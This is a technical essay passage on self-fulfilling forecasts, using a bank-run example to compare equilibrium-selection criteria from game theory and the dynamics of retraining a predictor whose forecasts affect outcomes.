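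The game may describe something real even though its second player isn't a separate person. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine an accuracy-only AI that tries to match its forecast to its model of the world while the model keeps updating on what the forecast is going to be. Such a system could settle only at an equilibrium of the oracle game. The definition doesn't determine which equilibrium that would be, so payoff dominance and risk dominance are natural criteria to try. Oesterheld and colleagues don't apply them, but the results follow directly from the definitions.

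### Payoff dominance favours predictable events

At a fixed point p, the first player earns S(p, p) and the second earns S(p, f(p)), which are equal because f(p) = p. Both players earn the honest score G(p), so they always agree about which equilibrium is better. In the oracle game, payoff dominance therefore selects the fixed point with the highest honest score.

Under the quadratic and logarithmic rules, 0.1 and 0.9 tie and both beat 0.6, so no forecast is payoff dominant. An outcome bonus of 0.05 for a run breaks the tie in favour of 0.9. The expected bonus is 0.05q for the first player and 0.05f(p) for the second, so each player's bonus depends only on the other's choice, just as the depositors could not avoid the charge for someone else's decision to stay. The bonus therefore makes the run payoff dominant without changing any best reply.

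Team reasoning can support payoff dominance, but it doesn't limit players to equilibria. In this theory, players ask "What do we want?" and each then does her part. Gold and Colman use it to defend the choice of payoff-dominant outcomes, and also to explain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the cooperative outcome is not an equilibrium. A single predictor might follow payoff dominance more easily than two depositors do, because it has nobody else to distrust, and the two players of the oracle game would make an unusually close team. In the bank example with the quadratic rule, if both players declare a run certain, the first earns 1 and the second earns 0.892, which is better for both than any fixed point. The second player could gain another 0.006 by reporting the true chance, 0.946, but a team player would still declare a run certain.

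Payoff dominance describes an odd predictor, one that chooses only among fixed points but compares their scores. It differs from an accuracy-only predictor, which doesn't compare scores, and from a score maximiser, which doesn't limit itself to fixed points. A developer could deliberately build such a predictor by having the system list its self-consistent forecasts and announce the one with the highest honest score. The system would then have a built-in preference for making events predictable.

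### Risk dominance between two forecasts

To apply the product formula, suppose that both players may choose only between two fixed points, a and b. If both are choosing a, the first player would lose S(a, a) − S(b, a) by switching to b. The second player would lose S(a, f(a)) − S(b, f(a)), which is the same amount, because f(a) = a. The product of the losses is therefore the square of this amount, and a risk dominates b when

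S(a, a) − S(b, a) > S(b, b) − S(a, b).

The two sides are divergences, which measure the loss from announcing b when the truth is a and the loss from the opposite mistake. The comparison depends on the response map only in that a and b are fixed points, so the public's reaction to any other forecast makes no difference.

Under the quadratic rule, both sides equal 2(a − b)² for a yes-or-no event. With more outcomes, both equal the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of probabilities. The two mistakes therefore always lower the expected score by the same amount, so risk dominance never favors one fixed point over another under this rule.

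Under the logarithmic rule, this cost is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it usually changes if we swap the two forecasts. If the players may choose only 0.1 or 0.6, each of them faces these payoffs:

| Own choice | Other chooses 0.1 | Other chooses 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.325 | −1.424 |
| 0.6 | −0.876 | −0.673 |

Switching from 0.6 to 0.1 loses 0.751, while switching from 0.1 to 0.6 loses 0.551, so 0.6 is risk dominant. But both players have higher payoffs at 0.1, so the two criteria conflict, as they did for the depositors. Between 0.6 and 0.9, the losses are 0.311 and 0.226, so 0.6 is again risk dominant. Between 0.1 and 0.9, the losses are both 1.758, so neither is risk dominant. Under the logarithmic rule, the middle forecast therefore risk-dominates the other two, although it has the lowest honest score of the three.

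This is because the logarithmic rule penalizes overconfidence severely. Announcing 0.1 when the true probability is 0.6 loses more expected score than announcing 0.6 when it is 0.1. In general, a forecast is risk dominant if the honest-score curve G bends more sharply near its rival than near itself. The expected score lost by announcing b when the true probability is a equals the gap, at a, between the curve and its tangent line at b. If the curve bends sharply near b, this gap grows quickly as a moves away from b. The logarithmic curve bends most sharply near 0 and 1, so of any two fixed points, the one closer to 0.5 is risk dominant.

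The strictly proper rule with honest score G(p) = e^(2p), whose curve bends more sharply as p rises, reverses this. Switching from 0.1 to 0.6 now loses 1.221 in expected score, and switching from 0.6 to 0.1 loses 0.877, so 0.1 beats 0.6. It also beats 0.9, by 4.851 to 2.874. Oesterheld and colleagues use steeper exponential rules to bring a score maximiser's best announcement close to a fixed point when there are only two outcomes. They consider such rules impractical because the same error is penalised vastly more in one part of the range than in another.

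The next table applies both criteria to the same bank and the same response map.

| Scoring rule | Payoff dominance | Risk dominance, two forecasts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.1 and 0.9 tie | All three tie |
| Quadratic plus 0.05 for a run | 0.9 | All three tie |
| Logarithmic | 0.1 and 0.9 tie | 0.6 |
| Exponential, G(p) = e^(2p) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Its mirror image, G(p) = e^(2(1 − p)) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

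Every forecast in the example is risk dominant under some strictly proper scoring rule, even though the bank and its depositors are the same in every row. These results reflect how the rule penalizes different errors and provide no information about how the public responds to forecasts.

### Why the two-forecast comparison misleads

Selecting 0.6 under the logarithmic score looks especially strange because retraining, in which the newspaper repeatedly corrects its own forecast, moves the forecast away from 0.6. Risk dominance normally favours equilibria that are hard to dislodge. Van Damme notes that in models of learning and evolution with occasional mistakes, the risk-dominant equilibrium is often the one that survives in the long run.

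The mistake was to limit the players to two forecasts. A player in a two-by-two game makes the same choice despite slight doubts about the other player, but a forecaster who can name any probability adjusts her forecast. If she thinks q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6, her best reply under any strictly proper rule is to announce the average, 0.35, which isn't an option in the two-forecast game. All strictly proper rules produce the same best replies in the full oracle game, so a criterion that satisfies best-reply invariance should select the same equilibrium under all of them. The two-forecast comparison can select different ones because it leaves out those best replies.

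For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten define risk dominance by the tracing procedure, which van Damme describes in detail. To compare two equilibria, each player first assumes that the others will play one of them, without knowing which. We treat every probability of the first equilibrium, from 0 to 1, as equally likely and work out each player's best reply to each probability. The resulting distribution of replies is what the players initially expect of one another. They then gradually replace these expectations with the others' actual plans. The equilibrium they finally reach is the risk-dominant one.

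Harsanyi and Selten designed the procedure for games with finitely many choices, but it extends easily to the oracle game. To compare 0.1 with 0.9, we start with expectations spread evenly between them. The average expected forecast is 0.5, and the average of f(p) over the same range is 0.484. If t is the weight on the other player's actual plan, the best replies are

p = t·q + (1 − t)·0.5

q = t·f(p) + (1 − t)·0.484.

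At t = 0 the first player announces 0.5. Her forecast falls to about 0.486 at t = 0.5 and 0.267 at t = 0.9, and it reaches 0.1 at t = 1, so 0.1 is risk dominant over 0.9. The same procedure ranks both 0.1 and 0.9 ahead of 0.6. The scoring rule does not appear in these equations, and the result holds for every strictly proper rule. The procedure selects 0.1 over 0.9 because the public responds to a forecast of 0.5 with a true probability below 0.5.

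So this version of risk dominance does depend on the world, but it is harder to see why a predictor would follow it. The procedure models players who don't know which equilibrium the others have in mind, and it treats their ignorance as a uniform distribution, which is close to the coin-toss reasoning that Gold and Colman reject. In the oracle game, both players represent parts of one predictor. That predictor might start from a forecast of 0.5, but it might equally start from last week's forecast or from whatever its training data made likely.

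### Should the audience's payoffs count instead?

An obvious reply is that the oracle game has the wrong players. The depositors are real people with money at stake, and their payoffs produced the response map, whereas the second player in the oracle game is a mathematical device whose payoff is a score.

A public forecast also strengthens the case for payoff dominance among the depositors. Harsanyi gave up the principle because players can't always trust each other to choose the better equilibrium. If both depositors believe a forecast of 0, each expects the other to stay, so staying is in her interest. Aumann's argument concerned promises from people who would gain by being believed, and a newspaper may not gain that way. Carlsson and van Damme's result depends on depositors receiving slightly different information, but readers of a published forecast all see the same number.

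But payoff dominance can rank the forecasts only if the audience agrees on which outcomes are better. If some readers have bet on the bank's collapse, no forecast is better for everyone. A similar conflict arises in the "battle of the sexes", a game where both players want to make matching choices but each prefers a different match. Payoff dominance selects neither match. Lahiri defines risk dominance separately for each player, and shows that if each makes her own risk-dominant choice, their choices can fail to match, which isn't an equilibrium.

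Even when everyone in the audience wants the same outcome, the equilibrium selected can depend on the size of the audience and the selection method. Van Damme describes a game equivalent to a bank with n depositors, where staying pays 1 only if all of them stay, and withdrawing gives a safe payoff. With three depositors and a safe payoff of 0.35, the tracing procedure selects staying, because 0.65² = 0.4225 is greater than 0.35. Carlsson and van Damme's method, based on slight uncertainty about payoffs, selects withdrawing, because 0.35 is greater than 1/3. With 100 depositors, the tracing procedure selects staying only if the safe payoff is below about 0.03, and Carlsson and van Damme's method only if it is below 0.01. Payoff dominance selects staying whenever the safe payoff is below 1.

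We also can't assume that people will act as either criterion predicts. Gold and Colman report that when two players only have to match each other's choice, and one match pays both of them more, virtually everyone chooses the better one. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* describes a different two-by-two game, in which one equilibrium was both payoff dominant and risk dominant, but only half of the subjects chose the strategy that belonged to it. A newspaper that worked out its response map from the depositors' payoffs could therefore get the map wrong, and so be wrong about which forecasts would come true. It would do better to observe how depositors react and use their payoffs only to judge which of the accurate forecasts they would prefer.

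## Do other selection criteria from game theory narrow the choice?

Most other criteria from game theory don't narrow the choice. Convergence stability, which biologists use to study gradual evolution, rules out 0.6 but doesn't favor 0.1 or 0.9 over the other. The remaining criteria either allow all three forecasts or require something that a lone predictor lacks, such as a second player with different information.

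### Small mistakes

Suppose a depositor who withdraws gets nothing, instead of the 0.6 in the earlier example. If both depositors withdraw, neither can gain by staying, because a depositor who stays alone also gets nothing. Both withdrawing is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but staying is better if there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the other depositor will stay by mistake.

Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfection rules out equilibria like this. We alter the game so that every player makes every possible mistake with some small probability. An equilibrium is perfect if the altered games have equilibria that approach it as those probabilities shrink to zero. Selten was mainly concerned with games played in stages. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he explains that he wanted to exclude equilibria that depend on irrational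 behaviour in parts of the game the players never reach, such as carrying out an empty threat. The newspaper's problem has no empty threats, because the response map gives the depositors' real reaction to every forecast, including those the newspaper never publishes.

Perfection removes little when equilibria are strict, meaning that any player who deviates alone does worse. When withdrawing pays 0.6, both of the depositors' equilibria are strict, because a depositor who deviates alone loses 0.4 in one and 0.6 in the other. A small enough chance that the other depositor makes a mistake doesn't make deviating worthwhile. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, note that strict equilibria pass every established test of this sort.

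In the oracle game, the two-player game built from the response map, every self-consistent forecast is a strict equilibrium, because a strictly proper scoring rule gives each player only one best reply. Under the quadratic rule, for example, deviating by 0.05 lowers either player's payoff by 0.005, whether the fixed point is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9.

Since the players can name any number from 0 to 1, mistakes do shift the equilibria slightly. Suppose each player slips 1% of the time and names a random number, with every number equally likely. The best reply under any strictly proper rule is to report the average of what might happen, so

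p = 0.99·q + 0.01·0.5

q = 0.99·f(p) + 0.01·0.4885,

where 0.4885 is the average of f over the whole range. These equations have three solutions, with p at about 0.113, 0.611 and 0.876. As slips become rarer, the solutions approach 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so all three forecasts are perfect.

More frequent slips would narrow the choice. At a rate of 5%, only one equilibrium is left, with p at about 0.175. But if every slip landed on 0.9 instead of on a random number, a rate of 5% would leave only 0.9. The choice would then depend on what we assumed about the mistakes. (Mistakes that keep happening while a predictor learns raise a separate question, which belongs with retraining.)

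The fixed point at 0.6 also persists if the depositors change slightly, even though retraining moves forecasts away from it. If every forecast produced a chance of a run 0.01 higher than before, the fixed points would move to about 0.118, 0.557 and 0.925. The middle one would move furthest, and in the opposite direction from the others, but it wouldn't disappear, because the curve crosses the diagonal there. A fixed point where the curve only touched the diagonal could disappear after a tiny shift. The middle fixed point in the bank example would disappear only if we lowered the whole curve by more than 0.022 or raised it by more than 0.054.

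A fixed point is essential if every map close enough to the original has a fixed point nearby. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, traces the idea to M. K. Fort in 1950 and its use for equilibria of games to Wu and Jiang in 1962. The fixed points 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all essential.

### Rivals and gradual change

In evolutionary game theory, players don't have to reason about each other. Strategies spread or die out depending on how well they do. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the main concept, evolutionary stability, in 1973. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread.

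A lone predictor has no population, but a developer could create one. Suppose a newspaper publishes one forecaster's forecast, and the developer keeps several rival forecasters whose forecasts are not published. The developer scores all of them on what happens to the bank over many similar weeks, and replaces the published forecaster with any rival that scores better. If the published forecast is a, a rival that forecasts p has an expected score of S(p, f(a)), because only the published forecast affects depositors.

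When a is a fixed point, the true probability is a and every other forecast scores worse, so no rival can displace 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. If a isn't a fixed point, a rival that forecasts f(a) does better. The forecasts that resist invasion are therefore exactly the self-consistent ones, so this criterion doesn't narrow the choice either.

A population that has reached an evolutionarily stable trait will stay there, but if the trait varies continuously, as body size does, small evolutionary steps may never take the population there. Geritz (1998) calls this a "serious drawback" and distinguishes resistance to invasion from convergence stability. A trait is convergence stable if, in a population near it, mutants slightly closer to it can spread but those slightly further away can't. Christiansen (1991) also treats these as separate conditions in *On Conditions for Evolutionary Stability for a Continuously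 Varying Character*.

For forecasts, the test is simple. If we hold the true probability at f(a) and move a rival's forecast slightly away from a, the rival's expected score changes at the rate

g′(a)(f(a) − a).

The curvature g′(a) is positive under the usual strictly proper rules, so slightly higher forecasts do better when f(a) is above a, and slightly lower ones do better when f(a) is below a. Gradual change therefore moves the forecast towards a fixed point where the slope of f is less than 1, and away from one where the slope is greater than 1. In the bank example, the slope is 0.4 at 0.1, 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9.

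The published forecast therefore drifts away from 0.6, as it did when the newspaper corrected its own forecasts, and ends at 0.1 or 0.9. No rival forecast displaces 0.6 if the newspaper publishes exactly 0.6, but the process never reaches 0.6 from any other starting forecast.

Whether this counts against 0.6 depends on why we want a criterion. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* argues that a strategy needs both properties to represent the outcome of long-term evolution. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* is concerned only with states that evolution could reach, so it uses a method that would miss any others. That makes sense for insects, which inherit their strategies. But a newspaper that can calculate the response map could simply publish 0.6, and the forecast would be right.

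*Continuous stability and evolutionary convergence* (Eshel, Motro and Sansone, 1997) shows that when mutations are small, long-term stability is equivalent to continuous stability, which combines the two properties. When strategies vary along a single dimension, as forecasts of a yes-or-no event do, the result barely depends on which mutations occur. This doesn't always hold with more dimensions, so the order in which rivals appeared might matter for an event with several outcomes.

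The argument also assumes that nobody reads the rivals' forecasts. If the developer published each one to the depositors of another, similar bank, a rival's expected score would be S(p, f(p)). Selection would then favour the forecast that maximises this score, which under the quadratic rule is a 100% chance of a run.

### Slightly different information about payoffs

When each depositor observed the safe payoff with a tiny private error, both ended up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Game theorists call this kind of game a global game, and Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved the result for two-player, two-choice games in general. Their proof repeatedly eliminates choices that can't be best, and it doesn't assume that players prefer safe choices.

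In the example of the two depositors, x is the payoff from withdrawing. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each depositor considers every value of x equally likely before observing anything. A depositor who observes a value above 1 withdraws whatever the other does.

Now suppose she observes 0.9. There is a 24% chance that the other depositor has observed more than 1 and will certainly withdraw. Staying therefore pays her at most 0.76 on average, which is less than the 0.9 she expects from withdrawing, so she withdraws. By the same calculation, she withdraws whenever she observes more than 0.852. Once both depositors know this about each other, staying becomes less attractive just below 0.852. The cutoff falls to 0.755 in the second round of this reasoning, then to 0.686, 0.637, 0.601 and 0.574, so by the sixth round a depositor who observes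 0.6 also withdraws.

The cutoff keeps falling towards 0.5. A second cutoff rises towards 0.5 by similar reasoning, starting from observations below 0, where staying is always better. So each depositor has only one reasonable choice unless she observes exactly 0.5. Smaller errors mean more rounds, but the final cutoff is the same. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, work through an equivalent game with normally distributed errors.

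The uncertainty must be about something the depositors have in common. Van Damme and Carlsson's paper on stag hunts also considers independent shocks to each player. Suppose each depositor has a small chance ε of needing her cash so urgently that she withdraws regardless. If the other depositor otherwise stays, staying pays 1 − ε on average, which is at least 0.6 when ε is at most 0.4. Both staying and both withdrawing are then still equilibria, so independent shocks don't settle the choice.

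The newspaper example has one feature this method would need to choose among the three forecasts, but lacks another. The newspaper might well be unsure of the response map, and under extreme versions of the map only one forecast would be self-consistent. If every forecast produced a chance of a run 0.06 higher than in the example, up to a maximum of 1, only a high forecast would be self-consistent. If every chance were 0.03 lower, only a low one would be. But a global game also needs players who know slightly different things and must guess what the others know. Both players in the oracle game represent parts of one predictor and have the same evidence.

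Without that difference in information, elimination soon stops. The second player would never choose a q above 0.946, because no forecast makes a run more likely than that, so the first player would never announce more than 0.946. Similar steps rule out everything outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9, but the whole range remains, including all three fixed points.

### Why a public forecast can undo the result

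The depositors do have private information, so a global game among them might leave the newspaper with only one accurate forecast. But publishing a forecast gives them all the same information.

Morris and Shin add a public estimate of the payoffs to the depositors' private observations. If the private errors have standard deviation σ and the public estimate has standard deviation τ, the equilibrium is certain to be unique only if

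(σ² / τ⁴) · (σ² + τ²) / (σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

This requires τ to be at least about 0.174 when σ is 0.1, and at least about 0.053 when σ is 0.01. In the second case, a public estimate can therefore be five times less accurate than each depositor's private information and still allow several equilibria. The public estimate has this much influence because each depositor learns from it what the others have seen, as well as something about the payoffs.

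Hellwig (2002), in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, considers the case in which public and private information both become more and more precise. The original set of equilibria returns if the variance of the public signal shrinks faster than the square root of the private variance. For instance, if the private variance falls by a factor of 10,000, the public variance only has to fall by more than a factor of 100.

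Public information can move people more than its content justifies. Morris and Shin call this the publicity multiplier, and in their model it is largest just before multiple equilibria appear. They cite Michael Chwe's finding that the companies paying unusually high prices per viewer to advertise during the Super Bowl sold goods such as beer and Apple computers, which people find more attractive if others buy them too, rather than goods such as batteries. A forecast of a bank run is similar, since depositors care what other depositors have read. The multiplier helps explain how a response map could be steep enough to have several fixed points.

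In these models, the public signal is about payoffs, whereas the newspaper forecasts what the depositors will do. *Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2004) comes closer to the newspaper's problem. People in its model trade an asset and then decide whether to join an attack, such as a run on a bank. In one version, the asset pays less when the attack is larger, so its price works as a forecast of the attack. Once people see a price, each person has only one best choice. But when the errors in their information are small, more than one price can balance supply and demand, and each of these prices leads to an attack that justifies it. The bank example has the same structure, because each forecast produces only one chance of a run, but three forecasts match the chance they produce.

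This doesn't happen in every market. Angeletos and Werning find that very small private errors again lead to a unique outcome when the asset's value doesn't depend on the attack and traders face certain transaction costs.

People may also be less sensitive to the distinction between public and private information than the theory suggests. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, ran experiments with both kinds and found only small differences in behaviour. Even with public information, where the theory allows several equilibria, subjects settled on cutoffs, though these differed from the one that global games predict. These results describe how an audience behaves, so they could help a newspaper estimate its response map, but not choose between the fixed points of a map it already knows.

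### Swapping the names of the outcomes

Harsanyi and Selten also required a selection theory to ignore labels. If two games differ only in the names of the players or strategies, the theory should select the same equilibrium in both, apart from the names. For forecasts, swapping the names "run" and "no run" changes a forecast of p to 1 − p and the response map f(p) to 1 − f(1 − p).

Sometimes the swap leaves the problem unchanged. Suppose the bank's fixed points were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, with

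f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.5)(p − 0.9).

The swap leaves this map and the quadratic and logarithmic rules unchanged. A criterion that chose 0.1 would also have to choose 0.9, because the two differ only in name. The only single forecast such a criterion could select is 0.5. That forecast also has the lowest honest score, and gradual change moves away from it.

Similarly, the influential critic can't single out a song under the symmetry criterion if the public would respond to her in the same way whichever one she favoured. Giving each of the ten songs a 10% chance is self-consistent, but it has an honest quadratic score of only 0.1, compared with 1 for naming a certain winner. She could avoid this low score by drawing a song at random and announcing that it will win, a procedure that treats the songs alike even though the resulting forecast doesn't.

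In the original bank example, the swap turns the fixed points 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 into 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. This changes the problem, so symmetry doesn't rule out any of the three. It does exclude a rule such as "choose the lowest number", which selects 0.1 both before and after the swap and so favours a different outcome each time. But rules that don't depend on the labels can still select any of the three forecasts. Choosing the outer fixed point further from the middle one gives 0.1, choosing the nearer one gives 0.9, and choosing the middle one gives 0.6. Symmetry gives no reason to prefer one of these rules to another.

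The table covers these criteria together with payoff dominance and risk dominance.

| Criterion | What it needs | Does the bank example supply it? | Verdict on 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance, using scores | A choice limited to fixed points, with their honest scores | Yes, in the oracle game | Rejects 0.6; 0.1 and 0.9 tie under the quadratic and logarithmic rules |
| Payoff dominance, using depositors' payoffs | What depositors gain or lose from each outcome | No | None |
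| Risk dominance, two forecasts at a time | The cost of each error under the scoring rule | Yes, in the oracle game | Depends on the rule: a three-way tie if quadratic, 0.6 if logarithmic |
| Risk dominance, by the tracing procedure | Evenly spread starting expectations | Only by assumption | Selects 0.1 |
| Trembling-hand perfection | Rare mistakes | Only by assumption | Accepts all three |
| Resistance to invasion | Rivals whose forecasts nobody reads | Only if a developer adds them | Accepts all three |
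| Convergence stability | Gradual replacement over many rounds | Only if forecasting is repeated | Accepts 0.1 and 0.9, rejects 0.6 |
| Global games | Several players with different private information | Not for a single predictor | None |
| Symmetry | A problem that stays the same when the outcomes swap names | No | None |

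## Which forecast does repeated retraining reach?

In the bank example, repeated retraining reaches 0.1 from any first forecast below 0.6, and 0.9 from any first forecast above 0.6. If random errors keep disturbing the forecasts, the newspaper's forecast can eventually move from one of these values to the other. Which one it announces most often in the long run depends on the kind of error as well as on the depositors.

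Retraining means refitting the predictor to the outcomes that its last forecast produced, then announcing the new forecast. Suppose the newspaper's forecast p reaches depositors at so many similar banks that the newspaper can measure the resulting chance of a run, f(p), exactly. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, f(p) would have scored best on those outcomes, so the newspaper announces f(p) next, then f(f(p)), and so on. It stops changing its forecast only when the current forecast p satisfies f(p) = p.

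The newspaper doesn't need to know f to do this. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer can check whether a model is stable using only the data it produces. To check whether it is performatively optimal, she would have to compare it with every other model, each on the data that it would produce.

### Training that ignores the forecast's effect

Developers often adjust a predictor in many small steps instead of refitting it completely. Each step follows the gradient, the rate at which the expected score changes as the forecast rises. When a forecast affects its own outcome, this rate can be defined in two ways.

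Training can hold the outcome probability fixed at f(p) and measure only how well a slightly different forecast would have matched it. Programmers call this a stop-gradient, after a software command that makes a program treat a quantity as a constant. Treutlein and Hudson show that the resulting gradient is g′(p)(f(p) − p), the same expression that determined which unpublished rival forecasts could spread. The forecast moves in the same direction as in retraining and stops changing only at fixed points.

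Training can also account for the forecast's effect on the outcome. The gradient then includes the extra term f′(p)g(p), which moves a score maximiser away from accurate forecasts. Under the quadratic score, for example, a forecast of 0.9 keeps rising.

The two kinds of training can move a forecast in opposite directions. If the first forecast is 0.55, small stop-gradient steps lower it to 0.1, but training with the full gradient of the quadratic score raises it to 1, a forecast that a run is certain. The full gradient does the same to any first forecast above about 0.516.

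Ordinary training on recorded outcomes follows the stop-gradient automatically. Suppose the newspaper announces 0.5 and learns from a single bank under the quadratic score. A run raises its next forecast by twice the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the steps, and a week without a run lowers it by the same amount. The true chance of a run is 0.476, so on average the forecast falls slightly. This calculation does not include whether another forecast would have changed what the depositors did.

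Treutlein and Hudson add that the forecast's effect can return to training unnoticed, for example if developers try different training settings and keep the ones that produce the highest total score.

### Why retraining leaves 0.6

Suppose the newspaper's forecast differs from a fixed point p* by a small amount e. Near p*, a small change in the forecast changes the true probability by about f′(p*) times as much, so the next forecast differs from p* by about f′(p*) × e. Retraining therefore shrinks a small difference if the slope f′(p*) is between −1 and 1, and enlarges it if the slope is outside that range.

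| Fixed point | Slope of f | A miss of 0.01 after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0001 |
| 0.6 | 1.225 | 0.028 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.001 |

The requirement for small gradient steps is looser, since the slope only has to be below 1. The difference matters for forecasts that tend to defeat themselves. Suppose a higher forecast makes the regulator more careful, so that f has a fixed point at 0.5 and a slope of −1.5 around it. Retraining from 0.52 gives 0.47, then 0.545, then about 0.43, moving further from 0.5 each time. If the newspaper instead moves only a tenth of the way towards the measured chance each time, it goes from 0.52 to 0.515, then to about 0.511, and eventually settles at 0.5. In the original bank example all three slopes are positive, so under both methods 0.6 is unstable and the other two fixed points are stable.

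Macroeconomists have used the same test to choose among equilibria for decades. In their models, people's expectations about something such as inflation affect what it turns out to be. In the standard treatment, George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja's 2001 book *Learning and Expectations in Macroeconomics*, people use statistics to estimate the economy's behaviour from past data. An equilibrium is "E-stable" if expectations near it move towards it when people gradually replace what they expect with what their expectations produce. For a single number, this again requires a slope below 1. In a well-known model where a government prints money to cover its deficit, there are two steady rates of inflation, and people who learn this way can settle only at the lower one. But where two equilibria are both E-stable, the test doesn't determine which one people reach, and the outcome depends on what they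 expected at the start.

### The wider basin

The basin of attraction of a fixed point is the set of starting forecasts from which retraining ends there. Each round of retraining lowers a forecast between 0.1 and 0.6, but never below 0.1, and raises a forecast between 0.6 and 0.9, but never above 0.9. Forecasts below 0.1 rise towards 0.1, and forecasts above 0.9 fall towards 0.9. If the newspaper picked its first forecast at random, with every number from 0 to 1 equally likely, it would therefore end at 0.1 with probability 0.6 and at 0.9 with probability 0.4.

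This resembles risk dominance. In the game with two depositors, the threshold of 0.4 gives staying a basin 0.4 wide and the run a basin 0.6 wide. In a symmetric game of this kind, the width of each equilibrium's basin is proportional to the loss from deviating from that equilibrium, so the risk-dominant equilibrium has the wider basin.

We have no payoffs for the bank with three fixed points, but we can still compare the basins, and 0.1 has the wider one. Unlike the two-forecast comparison, this result doesn't depend on the scoring rule, because for a yes-or-no event the choice of strictly proper rule can change the speed of small gradient steps but not their direction.

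A wide basin makes 0.1 the more likely result only if the first forecast could be anything. A newspaper that starts at 0.65 will reach 0.9 however wide the other basin is. Treating all first forecasts as equally likely is a prior belief about where the newspaper starts, and that belief needs its own justification.

### When errors keep happening

Random errors can move a forecast across the boundary at 0.6. *Evolutionary games on graphs* traces the study of such errors to Dean Foster and Peyton Young, who defined stochastic stability in 1990. An outcome is stochastically stable if its long-run probability does not shrink to zero as the errors become vanishingly rare or small.

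Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, applied this idea to a population whose members switch to strategies that are doing well but occasionally choose at random. They found that in symmetric two-by-two games with two strict symmetric equilibria, the population spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant one. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, studied players who reply to incomplete information about past play and sometimes make mistakes. He proved a general theorem for calculating which equilibrium they play most of the time.

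For example, suppose a bank has 100 depositors, each of whom withdraws if she expects more than 40% of the others to do so. About 40 depositors must withdraw by mistake at the same time to start a run, and about 60 must stay by mistake at the same time to end one. If each mistake has a small probability ε, the chance of a run starting is roughly proportional to ε⁴⁰ and the chance of one ending to ε⁶⁰. Halving ε makes both events rarer, but it makes the start of a run about a million times more likely relative to its end. As ε shrinks, the depositors therefore spend nearly all their time in a run.

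For forecasts, we can measure how hard it is to escape from a fixed point with a potential, which works like the height of a landscape:

V(p) = −∫ (f(x) − x) dx.

If the newspaper moves its forecast a small fraction of the way towards f(p) each time, the forecast always goes downhill in this landscape. The fixed points 0.1 and 0.9 are the bottoms of two valleys, and 0.6 is the top of the ridge between them. The height of the ridge above a valley bottom, called the barrier, equals the area between the curve f and the diagonal over that stretch, which is about 0.0172 from 0.1 to 0.6 and about 0.0044 from 0.9 to 0.6. Small random errors of constant size therefore push the forecast out of the valley at 0.9 much more easily than out of the valley at 0.1.

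The time to escape grows exponentially with the height of the barrier, so a modest difference in height changes that time greatly. Suppose the newspaper moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards the measured chance each week, and errors add a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.016. In the long run, the forecast spends roughly 20,000 times as long near 0.1 as near 0.9.

In practice, however, repeated retraining may never reach the forecast that stochastic stability selects. With those numbers, a newspaper at 0.9 would take more than 140 years on average (about 7,500 weeks) to cross to 0.1, and a newspaper at 0.1 would take about 3 million years to cross the other way. An automated system that retrained every hour would leave 0.9 after about ten months but stay near 0.1 for thousands of years. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites Glenn Ellison's observation that such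 switches can take an extremely long time, though they are faster when a population can move through a series of nearby stable states. For a weekly forecast, the starting point is usually a better guide than stochastic stability.

### Wide basins with low barriers

In the original example, 0.1 has both the wider basin and the higher barrier, but one fixed point can have the wider basin while another has the higher barrier. Suppose we keep the same three fixed points and change how strongly depositors respond between them. The gap f(p) − p forms a triangle 0.02 deep in the middle from 0.1 to 0.6, and a triangle 0.1 high from 0.6 to 0.9. The new barriers are the areas of these triangles.

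| Response map | Random starts that end at 0.1 | Barrier out of 0.1 | Barrier out of 0.9 | Favoured by small constant errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 0.0172 | 0.0044 | 0.1 |
| Two triangles | 60% | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.9 |

Without errors, a random start still leads to 0.1 more often, because the boundary hasn't moved. But retraining now pulls a forecast near 0.1 back only weakly, while it pulls one near 0.9 back strongly. With errors of the same size as before, the newspaper's forecast spends more than a thousand times as long near 0.9 as near 0.1.

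This result assumes small errors that accumulate. Suppose instead that the newspaper makes no errors except for a very rare fault that replaces its forecast with a random number from 0 to 1. After each fault, the forecast settles at 0.1 with probability 0.6, so it spends 60% of its time there under either response map. The 100 depositors are closer to this case, because enough simultaneous mistakes can move them across the boundary in one step.

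*Coalitional stochastic stability* describes a theorem by James Bergin and Barton Lipman. If the error rate can differ from one state to another, then every stable state of the process without errors is selected by some pattern of errors. Even when the errors have a standard form, their size and the size of the population can matter. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* describes models in which a growing population switches from the payoff-dominant equilibrium to the risk-dominant one, and a large population switches again as the noise falls. So stochastic stability selects a forecast only once we know where the errors come from.

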